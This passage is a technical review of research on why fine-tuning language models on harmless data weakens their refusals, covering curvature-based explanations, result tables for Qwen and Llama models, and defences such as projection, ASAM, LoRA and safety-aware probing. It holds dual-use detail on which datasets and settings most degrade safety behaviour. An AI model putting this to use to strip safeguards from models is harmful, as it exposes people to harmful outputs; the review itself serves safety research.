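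The paper also argues that defences which project updates away from sharp directions protect a model only temporarily. Whether this is true depends on whether the sharp directions change during fine-tuning. In the original example, freezing w₂ at every step leads to (1, 1), so a fixed projection works. It would fail if moving w₁ made another direction sharp. The same question applies to AsFT, which fixes its alignment direction in advance, and to GuardSpace, a method from *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* that combines a safety-sensitive subspace with a null space meant to resist harmful changes.

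Projection may also work simply because it makes each update smaller. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) found that shrinking each update to the length it would have after projection, without changing its direction, restored refusals just as well.

### Which conditions the experiments tested

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small chat models on seven datasets. A language model graded the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The Alpaca top 100 dataset consists of ordinary instructions that earlier researchers had selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful examples.

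| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random 100 | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics, random 100 | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, top 100 | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
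| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safety in most cases, but not all. Llama trained with LoRA on summaries or mathematics scored 1.10, no worse than before, although the paper states that every kind of fine-tuning increased harmfulness. Training on mathematics weakened Qwen's safety far more than Llama's, so the dataset alone does not determine the risk.

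Springer and colleagues measured only the first condition directly. They estimated F separately for each weight matrix from 100 safe responses, after compressing the gradients to 4,096 dimensions, and found that the eigenvalues fell off steeply. A matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so some of the concentration comes from the sample size, and the evidence is the steep decline within those 100.

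Their second measurement, the overlap score, is dᵀFd, where d is the finished weight change. When they trained all the weights, this score was about as high for the bad-advice datasets as for openly harmful data, and much lower for the harmless datasets. But it did not clearly separate the Alpaca top 100 from harmless data, and under LoRA it did not clearly track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk before deployment. It can be used that way, but only after fine-tuning, because computing it requires d.

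They did not measure the initial overlap or the curvature term Hg, which they say requires too much computation for these models. They also did not track the safety loss over a run, so the fourth-power law remains untested.

Other evidence bears on the first two conditions. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) found that the gradient from a single safety example spans nearly the same directions as the gradient from a whole batch, which supports the idea that few directions matter. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of weight updates from useful, harmful and safety training. The overlap between harmful and safety updates was never the largest of the three pairs, although it might have been if both acted on a separate set of safety directions. Both findings could be true if refusals depend sharply on a few directions that other abilities also use. In that case, however, training on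 an ordinary task could itself push the weights along those directions from the first step.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing*, report evidence of such an early overlap. While fine-tuning Llama 2 on Alpaca, they compared the direction that improved the task with the direction that made harmful answers more likely and refusals less likely. The cosine between the two exceeded 0.3 in many layers and epochs, whereas two random directions among a million weights typically have a cosine of about 0.001. This doesn't quite test the second condition, because a harmful gradient need not lie in the sharp directions of F. But an overlap this large could weaken refusals immediately, even if the path doesn't bend. It may arise because Alpaca trains the model to do what the user asks, which a harmful answer also does.

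*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) offers a different explanation, which does not involve sharp directions. It builds on the idea of elasticity, that a fine-tuned model tends to revert towards its pretrained behaviour because the pretraining data far outnumber the safety data.

### Where safety is sharpest

Guo and colleagues looked for the fragile weights block by block. A block is one type of weight matrix in one layer, such as the down-projection, which produces the output of a layer's feed-forward part. For each block, they took 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals and computed the gradient g of each refusal's log-probability. They then averaged ggᵀ over the 100 pairs and defined the block's sharpness as the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix. For comparison, they repeated this with 100 science questions and their correct answers.

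The eigenvalues were more concentrated for safety than for science knowledge. In the original Llama model, the largest eigenvalue in each block made up, on average, 49% of the sum of the block's 64 largest for safety, compared with 27% for science. In layer 30, one of the last, the figures were 72% for safety and 22% for science.

The researchers then trained the model on about 10,000 harmful requests with refusals as the correct answers. This reduced safety sharpness roughly a hundredfold in most layers and cut the share of harmful requests the model answered to 0%. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples flattened the middle layers further. However, it raised safety sharpness in the last layer's down-projection by a factor of 11.2, compared with about 1.2 for a model trained on science questions.

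Guo and colleagues conclude that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a narrow route from recognizing a harmful request to refusing it, and that the rise in sharpness makes this route fragile. But the higher sharpness could be partly a symptom of weaker refusals. Their matrix uses fixed refusals instead of responses drawn from the model, so it grows whenever refusals become less likely. If a single score decides between refusing and answering, and the model refuses with probability p, the matrix reduces to (1 − p)². A fall in p from 99% to 96.7% increases this about elevenfold. Weaker refusals can't be the whole explanation, though, because the middle layers became flatter at the same time.

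To test causation, the researchers copied the last layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusal words at the start of its answer. But only a normalization and the final conversion to word scores follow the last layer, so copying its output would restore most of this preference no matter where in the model the damage had occurred. The damage to refusals was easy to undo. Training on ten safety examples after the run on 100 Alpaca examples reduced harmful answers to 0%, and making the model begin with an apology reduced them from 59.6% to 2.1% without further training.

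Guo and colleagues also tried to avoid the damage by choosing the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. One selection method lowered the rate of harmful answers for the three versions of Llama from 63–83% to 53–55%. With another method, one version did worse than with random examples. Selecting for low initial conflict therefore did not keep the models safe, which the drift theory would predict, although the selected examples may still have had considerable overlap.

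### SAM and low-rank adapters at two training lengths

If sharpness near the output causes the damage, flattening the loss during fine-tuning should limit it. Guo and colleagues tested LoRA and ASAM, a variant of SAM, on the original Llama and Qwen chat models and on versions with extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, on a benchmark of harmful requests after fine-tuning on Alpaca. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 6.2% for the original Llama, 7.3% for the original Qwen and 0% for the four versions with extra safety training.

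| Model | Ordinary, 100 samples | ASAM, 100 | LoRA, 100 | Ordinary, 5,000 samples | ASAM, 5,000 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 75.4 | 63.3 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 68.5 | 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 85.7 | 77.6 | 24.5 | 74.8 | 67.3 | 58.8 |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 59.6 | 42.1 | 11.0 | 67.6 | 49.4 | 31.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 63.6 | 32.7 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 60.3 | 9.1 |
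| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 72.4 | 18.7 | 0.1 | 69.4 | 52.1 | 21.2 |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 67.5 | 24.5 | 2.5 | 57.6 | 34.2 | 16.7 |

With 100 samples, the average rate was 7.5% for LoRA, 43% for ASAM and 71% for ordinary fine-tuning. With 5,000 samples, it was 30% for LoRA, 55% for ASAM and 66% for ordinary fine-tuning.

ASAM's average benefit shrank from 28 points to 11. It disappeared for the original Qwen model and nearly disappeared for the original Llama. Even where ASAM still helped, at least a third of the harmful requests succeeded. For Llama with 10,000 safety examples, however, the benefit was about 18 points at both training lengths.

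Guo and colleagues attribute the early protection to lower sharpness near the output, but they report no sharpness measurements for models trained with ASAM or LoRA. The two methods may have changed the model less than ordinary fine-tuning did. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 samples lowered the original Llama's score on the MMLU knowledge test from 68.6% to 55.0%, and 5,000 samples lowered it to 28.0%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. With LoRA, the score was 68.2% after 100 samples and 65.3% after 5,000. Guo and colleagues also do not report how much each model learned from Alpaca, which a fair comparison would require, and the methods took different numbers of steps because they used different batch sizes.

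### Safety-aware probing

Wu and colleagues propose safety-aware probing (SAP), which also perturbs the weights, but does this to check whether training on the task is moving the model towards harmful behaviour. Each training step works as follows.

1. Use pairs of safe and harmful answers to the same requests to find the direction in weight space that makes the model more harmful. Call it h.
2. Move the weights a tiny distance along h and see whether the task loss rises or falls. If it falls, ordinary training is likely to move the model the same way.
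3. Choose a small vector to add to the activations of the middle layers so that the harmful move becomes less attractive, meaning that it raises the task loss more or lowers it less.
4. With this vector in place, compute the task gradient and apply it to the original weights. Then discard the vector.

To first order, the change in task loss in step 2 is proportional to h·g, where g is the task gradient. Training moves the weights along −g, so making h·g larger turns the update away from h. SAM and AWP update the weights with the gradient computed at the perturbed weights, which favours flat regions. SAP uses the perturbed weights only to choose the vector, and its objective does not require the loss to be flat around the final weights.

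Wu and colleagues fine-tuned three models of about 7 billion weights on 2,000 Alpaca examples with LoRA. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 32.5% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 37.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 23.1% after SAP. Task performance with SAP matched that of ordinary fine-tuning. When they trained all the weights of a 0.6-billion-weight model, the rate of unsafe answers was 39.8% with ordinary fine-tuning and 25.5% with SAP. SAP made each step take about 2.5 times as long but hardly changed memory use.

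SAP left the models safer than they were before fine-tuning, but it also used 50 safe and 50 harmful answers that ordinary fine-tuning did not. Lisa, another defence that uses safety data, averaged 25.9%, which suggests that much of the gain comes from having such data. The ablations vary the layers, step sizes and safety examples, but none replaces the chosen vector with a random one of the same size.

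### A long path from a flat start

SAP recomputes the harmful direction at every step, whereas sharpness measured before fine-tuning describes only the starting point. In the two-weight example, the initial measurement correctly shows that w₂ is sharp and that the task gradient has no component along it. But the cosine between the task gradient and the sharp direction rises to 0.1 by the time w₁ reaches 0.1, and to 0.53 near the end of training.

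Something similar can happen in ordinary training. Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed stochastic gradient descent on losses with a few sharp directions and many flat ones in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*. The overlap between the gradient and the sharp directions tends to fall at first, then rises and settles at a high level. A developer who checked only the first steps would see the overlap shrinking. The analysis concerns the sharp directions of the training loss, which need not be the ones that matter for safety.

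Sharpness can also change during fine-tuning. Llama trained with 10,000 safety examples was initially about a hundred times flatter than the original in most layers, but fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples still raised its rate of harmful answers from 0% to 59.6%. The original model reached 75.4%, so the difference in outcome was small compared with the difference in sharpness. Flattening a model during pretraining has the same limit. It reduces the damage from a given weight change at the start, but can't ensure that the loss stays flat as fine-tuning continues.

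Knowing how far the weights will move is not enough to predict whether fine-tuning will weaken safety behaviour. In experiments with harmful data, *Safety Anchor* (2026) found that models became harmful again within a distance of 1 from their original weights, while harmless fine-tuning moved them more than 2.

A developer would learn more by recomputing three quantities at each saved checkpoint: the Fisher matrix on safety examples, the overlap between the next task gradient and that matrix's sharp directions, and the probability of refusal. Guo and colleagues measured sharpness only before and after the 100-sample run, so it is unknown whether the last layer kept sharpening over 5,000 samples as LoRA's protection wore off.
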